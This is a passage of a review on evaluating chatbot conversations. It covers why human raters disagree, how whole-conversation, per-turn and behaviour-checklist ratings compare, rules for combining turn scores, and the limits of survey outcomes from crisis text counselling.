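Two raters can share a standard and still disagree because they imagine the user differently. *GrowLoop* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a study of how human-like chatbot replies seem, describes a user who has just argued with her long-distance boyfriend. She breaks off the conversation, saying she is going to sleep, and the chatbot tells her to get some rest and not to think about it too much. One rater found this reply too brief to comfort her, while another thought she wanted to be alone and approved of the restraint. Both might agree that a chatbot should comfort people who want it.

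Missing information makes disagreement more likely. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on OpenAI's test of health conversations. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. For a subset of the cases, physicians had separately recorded what kind of uncertainty the user's prompt involved. When the prompt lacked context or was ambiguous, the odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high as when there was no uncertainty, apparently because the physicians had to guess the patient's circumstances. When the only uncertainty was that the medicine itself was unsettled, the odds were practically unchanged, at 1.01 times.

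The effect is clear but accounts for only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. The comparison also uses different prompts, which may differ in other ways. A stronger test would be to add the missing fact to the same prompt and check whether the physicians agree more.

Raters can also interpret the user's request differently. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined disagreements in two large collections of human judgements about pairs of chatbot replies. In 20% of the disagreements analysed from one collection and 22% from the other, the prompt allowed two sensible interpretations and each reply followed a different one. For example, a user asked a chatbot to pretend to be a database server. One reply described the server's qualities in the first person, and the other displayed a command prompt.

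### Different standards

Lin and colleagues had three experts rate 712 chatbot replies as fatal, poor or good. All three gave the same rating to 364 replies, or 51.1%. The researchers traced the disagreements to three sources:

- expression style, such as length, tone and stock phrases
- contextual perception, meaning what the rater thinks the user feels or wants
- response boundaries, such as whether to offer advice or extend the topic

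Raters who differ in contextual perception read the conversation differently, as in the case of the user going to sleep. In the other two kinds of disagreement, they apply different standards. One user, about to be late on the third day of a new job because of subway maintenance, asks whether to make up an excuse. The chatbot explains at some length why the truth is good enough. One rater calls the reply verbose and formulaic, and another calls it logical and thorough. A second user, thrilled with a new apartment, asks about buying plants, and the chatbot suggests checking the light and wind on the balcony first. One rater thinks this spoils the mood, while another finds it considerate.

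Lin and colleagues attribute such differences to the raters' experiences, cultures and preferences, and argue against training the differences away. Their examples are convincing, but they didn't have the experts rate the same replies twice, so it is unknown how many of the 48.9% of replies without unanimous ratings reflect slips or changes of mind.

Zhang and colleagues also found that differences in taste were a common cause of disagreement. Length contributed to 38% of the disagreements from one collection and 44% from the other, and formatting to 20% and 32%. A disagreement could have several causes. They conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences rather than rater error. However, they inferred the causes by reading the replies afterwards. If one reply is 356 words long and the other 53, length is an obvious explanation, but the raters may have chosen for another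 reason.

The psychiatrists provide better evidence because they differed consistently and explained why. Across all the scales, the most lenient psychiatrist scored a reply higher than the strictest in 52% of comparisons and lower in 15%. Random errors would have gone both ways about equally often. In interviews, one psychiatrist said they first asked whether a reply could hurt someone. Another cared most about whether it would lead the person to seek help, and the third stressed cultural context.

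A steady gap could also mean that one rater uses the scale more harshly, and people can invent reasons after the fact. But the strict rule about disclaimers explains why the gap was 1.69 points for the limits of AI and only about 0.4 for some other qualities, which harshness alone doesn't. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) describes a statistical way to look for a similar pattern, which separates how hard an item is, how each rater tends to label, and which raters tend to side with each other. In its case study, particular pairs of raters consistently agreed or diverged, which suggests shared ways of judging rather than random error.

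### Who does the rating

If standards come from training or background, different groups of raters should rate the same conversations differently. Finch, Finch and Choi (2024) tested this in *Exploring the Impact of Human Evaluator Group on Chat-Oriented Dialogue Evaluation*, using 400 conversations between students and four chatbots, each 30 turns long. Their raters were 46 students who had held the conversations, eight students who only read them, 32 crowdworkers and three chatbot developers. Each group rated some or all of the conversations on eight qualities.

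Agreement between groups on overall quality, rated on a five-point scale, was low, with Krippendorff's alpha ranging from 0.23 to 0.51 depending on the pair of groups. Much of the disagreement evidently came from differences between individuals rather than between group standards, since the crowdworkers agreed with one another at only 0.29, hardly better than they agreed with either group of students. The developers agreed with one another more, at 0.61, but there were only three of them, and all had worked on the same chatbot project.

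The choice of rater group mattered less for comparing chatbots. On the five-point scale, switching between groups other than the developers rarely changed the estimated gap between two chatbots by more than 0.2 standard deviations. Results were less stable when raters chose between two conversations. The developers saw much larger differences between chatbots than the other groups did. On grammar, their average gap was 1.10 standard deviations, compared with 0.43 to 0.58 for the other groups. A team that rates its own kind of product may therefore notice differences that ordinary users barely notice.

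Expertise also mattered in DICES. A safety specialist's verdict differed from the crowd's majority on 34% of the 350 conversations. The specialist called the conversation unsafe and the crowd called it safe in 30% of all conversations, and the reverse happened in 4%. This imbalance suggests different thresholds rather than random error. The specialists came from a team that writes rating guidelines, so they may have been applying company policy as well as their own judgement.

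Aroyo and colleagues also recruited raters across age and ethnic groups to see whether background mattered. It did, but which group agreed most depended on the measure. Latine raters had the highest agreement on a chance-corrected coefficient, while White raters had the largest share giving the most popular answer. Both measure agreement within a group, so they don't show whether different groups reached different verdicts.

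*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) covers a more varied group, 1,500 people from 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. Participants chose their own topics, often controversial ones, and scored the replies. The models' ranking depended on who was scoring. Compared with the overall ranking, Mistral 7B was seven places higher among participants from Africa, Llama 7B was seven places lower in Asia, and PaLM 2 was four places lower in the US. But random samples of 100 people also produced noticeably different rankings, so some of the regional shifts may be due to chance.

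Topics mattered too, and people in different places asked about different things, so the regional comparison is harder to interpret. Kirk and colleagues reduced this problem by balancing the types of conversation. They also found that preferences still differed among people who had typed essentially the same prompt, such as "Does God exist?"

In the US sample, no model was participants' first choice more than 45% of the time. Participants usually saw four replies, so random choice would give 25%. No single model would have satisfied most people, although some may have had little preference between two good replies.

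Group averages can miss most of the disagreement. *Who and What?* (2026) concludes that labels may vary largely because individuals react differently to particular items, not because of the raters' characteristics alone. A difference between groups is evidence that disagreement isn't all noise, but there may be real disagreement between individuals even when no group difference is found.

### No settled preference

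Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that raters often have no view to report. Developers who train models on human ratings, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), assume that each rater has a preference, that the form captures it, and that combining many ratings produces something meaningful. Other researchers have questioned the last assumption, but Ghafouri and colleagues say it's necessary to check first whether there are preferences to combine.

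Ghafouri and colleagues start their argument from survey research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people gave nearly unrelated answers when asked the same political question at different times. Later experiments showed that people often form a preference on the spot, so "90% survival" and "10% mortality" lead to different choices. Ghafouri and colleagues sort ratings into four types. A non-attitude is an answer with no preference behind it, and a constructed preference is one the rater puts together from whatever seems important at the time. A measurement artifact comes from a faulty form or a confused rater. The remaining ratings are genuine preferences.

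Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM for pairs of very similar exchanges rated by the same person. Of the 683 pairs they found, 136 (20%) had scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They emphasise that the typical rater was this inconsistent on 56% of their own pairs. The overall figure is lower, presumably because raters with many pairs were more consistent.

They then classified 44 cases in which the same person had given different scores to an identical exchange. They judged 25 to be non-attitudes, 14 to be constructed preferences, four to be artifacts and one to be a genuine but unsettled preference. In one case, a person said "Hello" to the model and scored the same friendly reply 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

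The 57% figure covers only 44 cases, which the researchers selected because the scores differed by at least 15 points, so it doesn't show how common non-attitudes are among ratings in general, or even among PRISM's ratings. The researchers also used the content to classify each case, and treated a greeting as something nobody could have a real preference about. Their finding that all the inconsistencies on generic content were non-attitudes follows largely from that definition.

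Some of the disagreement may also come from how PRISM collected scores. Participants moved a slider without seeing a number, usually while looking at several replies side by side. A plain greeting might get 100 next to three poor replies and 50 next to three charming ones. Kirk and colleagues warned that the slider adds some noise within each person's scores, so a person's scores could vary even if they would always rank the same replies in the same order.

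For the PluriHarms dataset, 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. When prompts had the same meaning but different wording, 70.8% of score pairs were within 15 points, but 16.7% were more than 30 points apart. One person rated a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 in one wording and 0 in another. Ghafouri and colleagues note that such inconsistencies also occur among raters who pass attention checks, so inattention probably isn't the whole explanation.

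Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average. They interpret this as a bias towards leniency among inconsistent raters. However, someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so the filter may have removed some people with moderate views along with people who had no view.

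The evidence shows that some ratings don't reflect any preference, but it doesn't show that this is true of most ratings. For coaching or emotional support, a bigger problem seems to be constructed preferences, which raters form only when asked. Many raters have never considered whether an adviser should make a recommendation, so the wording of the form could push them all in the same direction, and adding raters wouldn't average out that bias.

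### Separating noise from genuine disagreement

Having people rate the same conversation twice shows how much of the disagreement comes from each rater's own inconsistency. *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022) did this with pictures. When people rated the pictures again after five months, their new scores correlated with their old ones at 0.788, while different people's scores correlated at about 0.67. Given this inconsistency, even two raters with identical views would be expected to correlate at only about 0.79. Dividing 0.67 by 0.79, a standard correction, suggests that raters' stable views correlate at about 0.85, so much of the apparent disagreement came from raters being inconsistent with themselves.

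In the HealthBench data, 81.8% of the variation in physicians' verdicts came neither from the criterion nor from how strict each physician generally was. That remainder combines physicians' steady reactions to particular cases with momentary slips, and researchers can't separate the two without repeat ratings. It therefore doesn't establish Borgohain and Mariathas's claim that the limit on agreement is largely structural.

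Researchers can test whether an unclear question is causing disagreement by giving a randomly chosen half of the raters a clarified version and comparing agreement in the two halves. Each rater sees only one version because raters who see both may remember their earlier answers. If agreement is higher with the clarified version, the original wording caused at least some of the disagreement.

The usual three ratings per conversation can't show whether raters disagree because they make mistakes or because they hold different standards. Suppose everyone holds the same standard but gives the wrong label 20% of the time, or suppose nobody makes mistakes but one person in five holds a standard that reverses the verdict. If each conversation gets new raters, both situations produce the same pattern of labels.

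| | Everyone slips 20% of the time | One in five holds a different standard |
|---|---|---|
| Three raters split two to one | 48% of conversations | 48% of conversations |
| 100 raters | Divide about 80 to 20 | Divide about 80 to 20 |
| Same person rates twice | Labels match 68% of the time | Labels always match |
| Same raters across many conversations | Dissenters keep changing | The same people keep dissenting |

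As the second row shows, even 100 raters aren't enough if each gives only one label. Researchers also need repeat ratings, or ratings from the same people on many conversations. A fixed panel of three can reveal a consistent difference between raters, as the panel of psychiatrists did, but it can't show whether the dissenter's view is a personal quirk or common in the profession.

Three ratings are too few to show how opinion divides. If two of three raters approve of a conversation, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all such raters who would approve runs from about 9% to 99%. With 104 raters and 80% approval, the margin is about 8 percentage points either way. Small panels can also make people seem to agree more than they do. If people divided 80 to 20 on every conversation, three raters would still be unanimous on 52% of them. A larger panel might therefore have split on some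 of the 51% of replies on which Lin and colleagues' experts agreed.

Comparing groups takes even more raters. DICES had about 22 raters in a typical ethnic group. Two groups of that size would have to differ by around 30 percentage points on a single conversation for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Comparisons over many conversations can detect smaller differences, as long as each group is large enough that one or two unusual raters don't determine the result.

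## Is it better to rate the whole conversation, each turn, or specific behaviours?

The rating form affects how much raters agree and can change which chatbot ranks higher. A rater might give the job conversation one overall mark, compare it with another conversation, mark each of the assistant's six turns, or tick which of several named behaviours occurred. Overall marks are quick and often good enough to show which chatbots people prefer. Ticking behaviours takes several times as long, but raters tend to agree more, and the results show what a chatbot did wrong.

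### What the rater does

To rate a whole conversation, someone reads it or takes part in it, then gives it one score, typically from 1 to 5. The rater has to remember every turn and decide how much each one matters. A 3 for the job conversation might mean that all six questions were mediocre, or that they were excellent but the recommendation was missing.

To compare two conversations, the rater reads them side by side and answers a question such as "Who would you prefer to talk to for a long conversation?", which Smith and colleagues used. A harsh rater and a generous one can make the same choice even if they would give different scores. But the choice doesn't show whether either conversation was good.

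To rate turns, the person gives a mark or a yes-or-no verdict on each reply, often while still chatting. In another version, they see two replies at each turn, one from each chatbot, and the one they pick becomes the next message in the conversation. Turn ratings can show where a conversation went wrong, unless the problem is that something is missing. In the job conversation, each question might earn full marks even though the recommendation never comes, because its absence can't be pinned to a single turn.

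The rater marks behaviours by reading a definition with examples and deciding whether each reply fits it. In an example from *Don't Forget Your ABC's* (Finch, Finch and Choi, 2022), a user says they are an artist and the chatbot answers, "You must be poor then." The rater only has to decide whether the reply is antisocial, not how much it harmed the conversation.

### Five methods and three pairs of chatbots

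Smith and colleagues compared five rating methods, using online workers in the United States. In three, workers chatted with a chatbot themselves, and each side sent six messages. In the other two, they read pairs of finished conversations.

BlenderBot3B, a chatbot with 2.7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), was compared with three others. The first was the same model without a minimum reply length, so its replies were shorter. The second was a smaller version with 90 million parameters. The third was the same size as BlenderBot3B but had no extra training on conversations, and its replies made less sense in context. The table shows how often workers chose BlenderBot3B when asked which chatbot they preferred.

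| Method | Against shorter replies | Against a smaller model | Against a model without dialogue training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between two replies at each turn | 74% | 49% | 93% |
| Choose between two conversations with people | 77% | 56% | 70% |
| Choose between two conversations that chatbots held with themselves | 82% | 55% | 66% |
| Approve or reject each reply from one chatbot | 55% | 59% | 64% |
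| Rate one whole conversation from 1 to 5 | 58% | 60% | 71% |

Smith and colleagues expected BlenderBot3B to be the better chatbot in every pairing, so they treated a higher win rate for it as a sign of a more sensitive method. By that standard, the best method depended on how the other chatbot differed from BlenderBot3B. Comparing whole conversations worked best when the difference was reply length, rating one whole conversation when it was model size, and choosing between replies when it was dialogue training.

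The study also compared how human and how interesting the chatbots seemed. Averaged over the three questions, the three methods that showed two chatbots together scored 79% or 80% on the reply-length comparison, while the two that showed one chatbot at a time scored 56% and 61%. On the comparison with the model without dialogue training, choosing between replies averaged 90%, and no other method exceeded about 71%.

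Smith and colleagues offer plausible explanations for these differences. A difference in length is obvious when the replies are side by side. A nonsensical reply is obvious to someone who has just asked the question, but less so to someone skimming a finished transcript. Small differences in quality may become noticeable only over a whole conversation.

The result for model size is the weakest of the three. The choices between replies came from roughly 40 conversations per comparison, so a win rate near 50% is uncertain by about 15 percentage points either way. Earlier research also found no statistically significant difference between these two models when raters compared conversations each model had held with itself.

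A higher win rate isn't necessarily more accurate. People normally talk to one assistant at a time, and workers who did so here barely noticed the difference in length. Showing replies side by side may have revealed a real preference for detail, or made length seem more important than it would in ordinary use. The workers' written reasons suggest that tastes varied. Those who picked longer replies often used words like "detailed", while those who picked shorter ones used words like "simple" and "direct".

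### Last impressions and forced choices

When workers talked to a single chatbot, they judged each reply and then rated the whole conversation, so Smith and colleagues could estimate how much each turn contributed to the final rating. They found that later turns tended to count for more and interpret this as a possible recency effect. But part of the extra weight may be justified, because the first messages were mostly greetings and gave workers little to judge.

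*Understanding User Satisfaction with Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2022) found a similar pattern in conversations with a practical goal. Whether the system made a successful suggestion in the final turn affected the overall impression more than the earlier turns did. That could also be reasonable, since the suggestion may be what the user came for. Neither study can tell us whether raters forgot the earlier turns or sensibly judged that endings matter. One way to test this would be to show different raters the same turns in a different order, where the content allows it.

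Smith and colleagues also found that ratings of single chatbots depended heavily on the day they were collected, perhaps because different workers were online, so all four models had to be tested at the same time. An average of 4.2 this week therefore can't safely be compared with an average of 4.0 from last month.

In a 2023 follow-up, *Towards Credible Human Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialog Systems Using Interactive Setup*, Liu, Lange and colleagues focused on ratings of individual turns. Some workers had to pick the better of two replies, while others could also select both or neither. The researchers calculated that detecting a gap of 10 percentage points would take 196 turns with the forced choice and 667 with the option to select both or neither.

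The forced choice is cheaper but can exaggerate small differences, because a slight preference counts as a full win when raters can't declare a tie. Of the two most similar chatbots, one won 62% of the forced choices and the other 38%. When workers could approve both replies or neither, they selected one chatbot's replies 57% of the time and the other's 51%, or 54% and 48% in a variant where workers wrote their own reply if they liked neither.

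Workers were also somewhat more likely to select the reply shown first (55% of the time, versus 49% for the other). Random ordering stops this preference from favouring one chatbot, but the preference still adds noise.

When workers approved or rejected replies from one chatbot at a time, the smallest model had the highest approval rate, at 94%, compared with 83% to 87% for three larger ones. Yet it had lost to one of those larger models when workers saw replies from both. Liu and colleagues suspect that some workers approved every reply. With only 11 to 13 conversations per model, one such worker could noticeably change the result. The researchers conclude that turn ratings alone can't adequately evaluate a whole conversation.

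### Sixteen behaviours

Finch and colleagues compared the behaviour checklist with the other forms of rating. They used 400 conversations of about 30 turns each between students and four chatbots, as in their later study of rater groups. The students rated each conversation on eight qualities, including overall quality, and after every two conversations they chose the better one.

Outside raters from a data-labelling company then produced 40 labels for each conversation. They rated the same eight qualities for the whole conversation, for each chatbot turn, and in comparison with another conversation. For the remaining 16 labels, they marked whether each chatbot turn showed a behaviour such as contradicting itself, ignoring the user or responding with empathy. A second rater repeated the work on 100 conversations so that the researchers could measure agreement.

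Raters agreed more on most of the behaviours than on most of the ratings and comparisons. The estimates of agreement were very uncertain for two behaviours, insulting the user and being impossible to understand, because both were rare. Agreement was similar for ratings and comparisons, except that raters agreed more about which of two conversations was better overall than about how good one conversation was.

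Training may explain part of the advantage. Before marking a behaviour, raters practised on three conversations, saw explanations of their mistakes, and had to make very few errors on the last one. Finch and colleagues describe this training as part of the behaviour method, so the study can't show how much of the agreement came from the definitions rather than the practice.

The number of behaviours raters label at once seems to affect agreement too. In a first trial, each task covered four to nine behaviours, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.18. Raters said they had too much to keep track of. After the researchers split the work into tasks of one to four behaviours, alpha rose to 0.49. The second trial had more graduate students, but alpha also rose among graduate students alone, from 0.39 to 0.50. These trials covered only a handful of conversations, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

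Together, the behaviour labels also explained more of the variation in the students' quality ratings of their own conversations than any other set of labels did. The most informative labels concerned emotional understanding, relevance, consistency and errors of common sense. How much factual knowledge the chatbot showed was a weak predictor. The students' ratings don't measure whether the conversations benefited them in their lives.

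The next table shows what each form of rating could detect and how long it took. The four chatbots make six pairs, and the middle column shows how many of those pairs a typical label could tell apart at the 5% significance level, using 32 conversations per chatbot or 32 pairs of conversations. The figures are averages over the published results for each label.

| Form | Pairs of chatbots told apart, out of 6 | Median time |
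|---|---|---|
| Mark 16 behaviours | 3.3 | 25.6 minutes per conversation |
| Rate each turn on eight qualities | 3.3 | 19.9 minutes per conversation |
| Rate the whole conversation on eight qualities | 2.3 | 2.8 minutes per conversation |
| Compare two conversations on eight qualities | 0.8 | 4.4 minutes per pair |

Finch and colleagues later dropped some of the behaviours, which cut the time to 15.2 minutes. Chatbots can also behave differently without differing in quality. For example, changing the topic was one of the labels that best distinguished the chatbots, but a change of topic can be welcome or annoying.

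Comparisons did worst here, although they had done well for Smith and colleagues. The most likely reason is the number of ratings, since a single comparison contains little information and the method needs many of them. With 32 pairs and no ties, one chatbot would have to win at least 23, or 72%, for the difference to be statistically significant. Smith and colleagues collected over 300 comparisons for a typical pair of models and question.

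Time also matters when choosing between the other forms. Marking the shorter list of behaviours takes 15.2 minutes, which is enough time for five whole-conversation ratings by different people. In the later study of rater groups, crowdworkers agreed about overall quality with an alpha of only 0.29. If we treat that as the reliability of one rating, the Spearman–Brown formula gives a reliability of about 0.67 for the average of five. That would make whole-conversation ratings an efficient choice for anyone who only wants to know how much people liked a chatbot. Finch and colleagues reach a similar conclusion and recommend adding behaviour labels to identify specific strengths and weaknesses.

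The chatbots in all of these studies are now obsolete, so their scores are only of historical interest. The comparison of methods is still useful, but it needs some care. Choosing between replies worked so well for Smith and colleagues because one chatbot often talked nonsense, and current assistants rarely differ so obviously. The 16 behaviours also came largely from the known faults of older chatbots, and none of them would capture flattery or the missing recommendation in the job conversation.

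### Behaviours that are hard to define

Newer studies confirm that people can agree well on named behaviours, even subtle ones. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) used 49 codes to mark signs of emotional dependence and harm in conversations with AI companions. The researchers could calculate Krippendorff's alpha for 36 codes. It was at least 0.60 for 34 of these, including 12 where it was above 0.80.

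The median raw agreement was 76.5%, which looks too low to fit those figures. For yes-or-no labels, chance agreement is at least about 50%, so two raters who agree 76.5% of the time can't have an alpha much above 0.53. The numbers are compatible if several people rated each conversation and the researchers counted only unanimous verdicts as agreement. The 13 missing codes also matter because alpha usually can't be calculated when a behaviour hardly ever occurs, and rare behaviours may be the most serious.

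Agreement depends heavily on the behaviour. *LoCar* (2026), a test of voice assistants in cars, found high agreement on whether the assistant used the right polite forms of address and how it handled harmful questions. Agreement was lower on whether it asked for clarification or followed up appropriately, since several replies could be acceptable.

Asking open questions, the behaviour on which the job conversation earned a perfect score, is hard to rate consistently. In *Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points* (2026), two people marked whether a chatbot's turn contained an open-ended follow-up, and their agreement (kappa) was only 0.34. The average was 0.62 across the eight yes-or-no labels, including this one, that were common enough to interpret. The researchers think that raters had trouble telling open-ended follow-ups apart from questions that merely continued the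 topic. A score of "6 out of 6 open questions" is therefore less objective than it sounds, because another rater might have counted four.

A single rater's standards can also drift. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) had one person label what people were doing in each message they sent to an AI while playing board games. When this person labelled 65 messages a second time, the two sets of labels matched well for most categories (kappa 0.84 to 0.96) but less well for "thinking aloud" (kappa 0.40), where the rater's threshold had shifted after a break partway through the work. Having raters relabel a few early items at the end would catch this kind of drift with little extra work.

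Some newer projects collect several kinds of label together. *InterMT* (2025), a dataset of conversations that mix text and images, has scores and pairwise choices for both single turns and whole conversations. Its main use is to test how well judge models match people's verdicts, not to establish which kind of label people should give.

### Repeatable rankings from noisy ratings

A ranking of chatbots can be highly repeatable even when individual raters disagree. In *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems*, Ji, Graham and colleagues (2022) had online workers chat with six chatbots each and then respond to seven statements, such as that the conversation was fun or that the chatbot stayed on topic. Workers answered on a slider from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", scored from 0 to 100.

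Ji and colleagues included a deliberately bad chatbot among the six to check the workers' ratings. It ignored what the user said and gave random replies from old conversations, with some of the words replaced by text from elsewhere. They excluded workers who didn't rate it significantly lower than the genuine chatbots, which removed about 30% of workers in the first run and 44% in the second.

This is a better screen than removing workers who disagree with the majority, because it compares each worker only with themselves. A worker with unusual tastes can pass as long as they dislike gibberish. It also catches workers who give everything top marks, which a check using only good conversations would miss.

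The researchers then standardised the ratings by subtracting each worker's average and dividing by the spread of that worker's ratings. This makes a 60 count as high from someone who usually gives 40 and low from someone who usually gives 80. Standardising removes differences in harshness, but workers who value different things will still disagree, for example if one likes short replies and another likes long ones.

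Ji and colleagues ran the whole experiment twice. The average scores of ten chatbots correlated at 0.969 between the runs, even though workers chose their own topics. Individual workers agreed much less. Among those who passed the screen, the correlation between two workers who had rated the same set of chatbots was most often between 0.6 and 0.7.

Averaging explains the difference. Suppose one chatbot is truly 5 points better than another on the 100-point scale, but individual ratings of each vary with a standard deviation of 25 points. If one person rates each chatbot, the better one gets the higher rating only about 56% of the time. If 100 people rate each, it gets the higher average about 92% of the time, and with 400 people each, over 99% of the time, because the errors in individual ratings largely cancel out. Each chatbot's score in the first run came from at least 100 conversations.

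The correlation of 0.969 is high partly because the chatbots ranged from fairly good to very poor. Ten similar chatbots would be harder to rank consistently. When the researchers tested which of two chatbots was significantly better, the results of the two runs matched for 82% of pairs. Ratings of whether the chatbot seemed robotic also replicated less well, with a correlation of 0.646.

Biases that most raters share, such as being impressed by length, don't cancel out and will reappear in a second experiment. Even when a ranking is repeatable, the rating of any single conversation can be unreliable, which matters to anyone who wants to find the bad conversations or train a model on the good ones.

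The slider itself may have helped. In *Towards Best Experiment Design for Evaluating Dialogue System Output* (Santhanam and Shaikh, 2019), groups of 40 people judged single chatbot replies in four ways. On readability, a standard measure of agreement was 0.59 for a six-point scale, 0.75 for ranking the replies, and 0.83 and 0.95 for two versions of an open-ended numerical scale. On coherence, it ranged from 0.77 for the six-point scale to 0.92.

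However, the people who used numerical scales also saw a human-written reply with a score already attached, and rated the chatbots' replies relative to it. That reference point could account for much of the extra agreement. It may also have led people to rate readability and coherence in the same way, as those ratings correlated at nearly 0.8, compared with 0.1 on the six-point scale. The form may have made ratings more reliable but less valid.

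### Turning turn scores into one score

Rating every turn produces a list of scores, and someone has to decide how to combine them. Suppose two advisers each have a four-turn conversation about leaving a job, and a rater scores each turn from 1 to 5. Adviser A asks two excellent questions, then forgets what the person said about their savings, and ends with an ordinary reply. Adviser B is adequate throughout and ends slightly better.

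| Rule | Adviser A (5, 5, 2, 3) | Adviser B (3, 3, 3, 4) | Better adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of all turns | 3.75 | 3.25 | A |
| Worst turn | 2 | 3 | B |
| Final turn | 3 | 4 | B |
| Credit at any turn (does any turn earn a 5?) | Yes | No | A |
| Weighted mean (weights 1, 2, 3, 4) | 3.3 | 3.4 | B |

Averaging the turn scores lets a good turn make up for a bad one. That is reasonable for style but not for dangerous advice, where the worst turn matters more. Scoring only the final turn makes sense if earlier turns matter only for how they affect the outcome. Giving credit for a behaviour that appears in any turn makes sense if the assistant needs to do it only once, such as telling the person to check their notice period.

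*Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search* (2022) models satisfaction with a whole conversation as a combination of satisfaction with its individual turns, where some turns can count more than others. The baseline weights all turns equally. But weights chosen to match people's overall ratings will also reproduce any recency effect in those ratings.

Rules based on one extreme turn are also sensitive to rating errors, especially in long conversations. If a rater wrongly marks 5% of good replies as bad, a conversation with six good replies has a 26% chance of at least one such error. With 15 replies, as in the conversations that Finch and colleagues studied, the chance is 54%. A worst-turn rule would make longer conversations look worse even if their quality were the same. Giving credit at any turn favours longer conversations, which have more chances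 to earn credit by mistake. A mean doesn't have either bias, and errors that differ from turn to turn partly cancel out.

The scoring rule can also change which model wins in real data. When Smith and colleagues had workers choose between replies from BlenderBot3B and its smaller version, BlenderBot3B won 48% of all turns. Without the first turn, where it often failed to say hello, it won 52%. But when the researchers awarded each conversation to the model that won most of its turns, BlenderBot3B won only 49% of conversations.

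A chatbot can win most turns but lose most conversations if it wins by wide margins and loses by smaller ones. For example, one that wins a conversation by six turns to none and loses two by four to two wins 10 of 18 turns but only one of three conversations. The differences between models in Smith and colleagues' data are too small to show which was better, which makes the choice of rule more important. They chose rules that separated the models most clearly, which was reasonable for studying sensitivity, but someone who wants an unbiased comparison of two chatbots should choose the rule before seeing the results.

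Even a sensible average of turn ratings may not match the participant's own rating of the conversation. In *What is wrong with you?* (Ghazarian, Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2022), experienced outside raters marked each reply from a voice chatbot as appropriate or not, then rated the whole conversation. The average of the turn labels correlated at 0.50 with the outside raters' scores for the whole conversation, but at only 0.16 with users' ratings of their own conversations.

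The first correlation may be too high because the same people supplied both kinds of label. Ghazarian and colleagues suggest that the second is low partly because users only heard the conversation and may have forgotten the early turns, while the raters could reread the transcript but couldn't hear tone of voice. An automatic measure of how positive users sounded, averaged over their turns, correlated better with the users' ratings, at 0.38.

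### The final reply or any reply

A conversation's score can depend heavily on which replies count. *DistressBench* gives credit only for the final reply. Rein and colleagues argue that advice in an earlier reply doesn't help if the model has since abandoned it.

There is also a case for the other rule, because someone who received a crisis line's number in the first reply can still scroll up and find it. Rein and colleagues examined 200 conversations in which a model had recognised the crisis but missed at least one of the steps that clinicians wanted, such as naming the right service. In 21% of the multi-turn cases, an earlier reply had offered some route to human help that the final reply left out.

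In a test on 41 multi-turn conversations with 1,500 verdicts, the judge models received new instructions to count a criterion as met if any reply met it. But every reply had to meet the criteria about avoiding harm. The new rule changed 202 of the verdicts, 193 of them from "not met" to "met".

| Rule | Raw agreement with clinicians | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Final reply only | 91.2% | 0.810 |
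| Any reply | 83.2% | 0.612 |

The final-reply rule matched the clinicians' grades more closely on all seven dimensions. But this doesn't show that it is the right rule, because the clinicians were told to grade only the final reply. If they had been told to give credit for any reply, the any-reply rule would probably have matched better. Rein and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the result as a check that the judge models applied the same rule as the clinicians.

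Labels for each turn could have settled which rule to use, since researchers can combine them under either one, but the clinicians agreed too little on these labels for them to be usable. Researchers could instead ask new clinicians to read whole conversations and judge whether the person received adequate support, without telling them which replies count. They could then check which rule better predicts those judgments. The choice matters because the any-reply rule raises some models' scores more than others and so can change their ranking.

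The best rule may also differ between criteria. The any-reply instructions already made an exception for harm, since a dangerous suggestion in the second reply remains dangerous regardless of the last reply. A phone number probably needs to appear only once, but if the user reveals a new plan in their last message, only the final reply can respond to it.

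## How much can the outcome of a conversation tell us?

All the forms described so far have someone judge the conversation. An outcome metric instead records what happened to the person. As in the job example, one outcome is weak evidence about one conversation, but averages over several hundred conversations can show which of two counsellors or chatbots does better.

Much of the best evidence comes from crisis counselling by text message, in which trained volunteers reply to strangers in distress. The service keeps every message and asks the texter afterwards how it went, so researchers have both the whole conversation and an outcome. Most of the studies below use data from Crisis Text Line, a free service in the US.

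*Large-scale Analysis of Counseling Conversations* (Althoff, Clark and Leskovec, 2016) examined 80,885 conversations that 408 counsellors held by text between November 2013 and November 2014. After each one, the counselling service asked the texter, "How are you feeling now? Better, same, or worse?" The paper counted "better" as a success and the other two answers as failures.

### Who answers the survey

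Texters answered the question after only 15,555 conversations, or 19.2%. The response rate was still low, at about 21%, in Crisis Text Line's *2022 National Summary* (2023). In the larger dataset that Zhang, Mullainathan and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2020) analysed in *Quantifying the Causal Effects of Conversational Tendencies*, 29% of conversations had a rating.

Roughly 62% of the texters who answered the survey felt better, judging by the success rates that Althoff and colleagues list for the most common issues. The share across all conversations would be 12% if nobody else felt better and 93% if everybody else did. Neither extreme is likely, but we can't rule out anything in between from the survey alone.

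People who answer the survey seem to differ from people who don't. Gallo, Pisani and colleagues compared the two groups' messages in *Linguistic-Based Methods for Understanding Survey Response Vs Non-Response* (2019) and found differences in their language, including in how many positive words they used. Some of the most serious cases are also missing from the data, because Crisis Text Line doesn't send the survey to people for whom it has called the emergency services.

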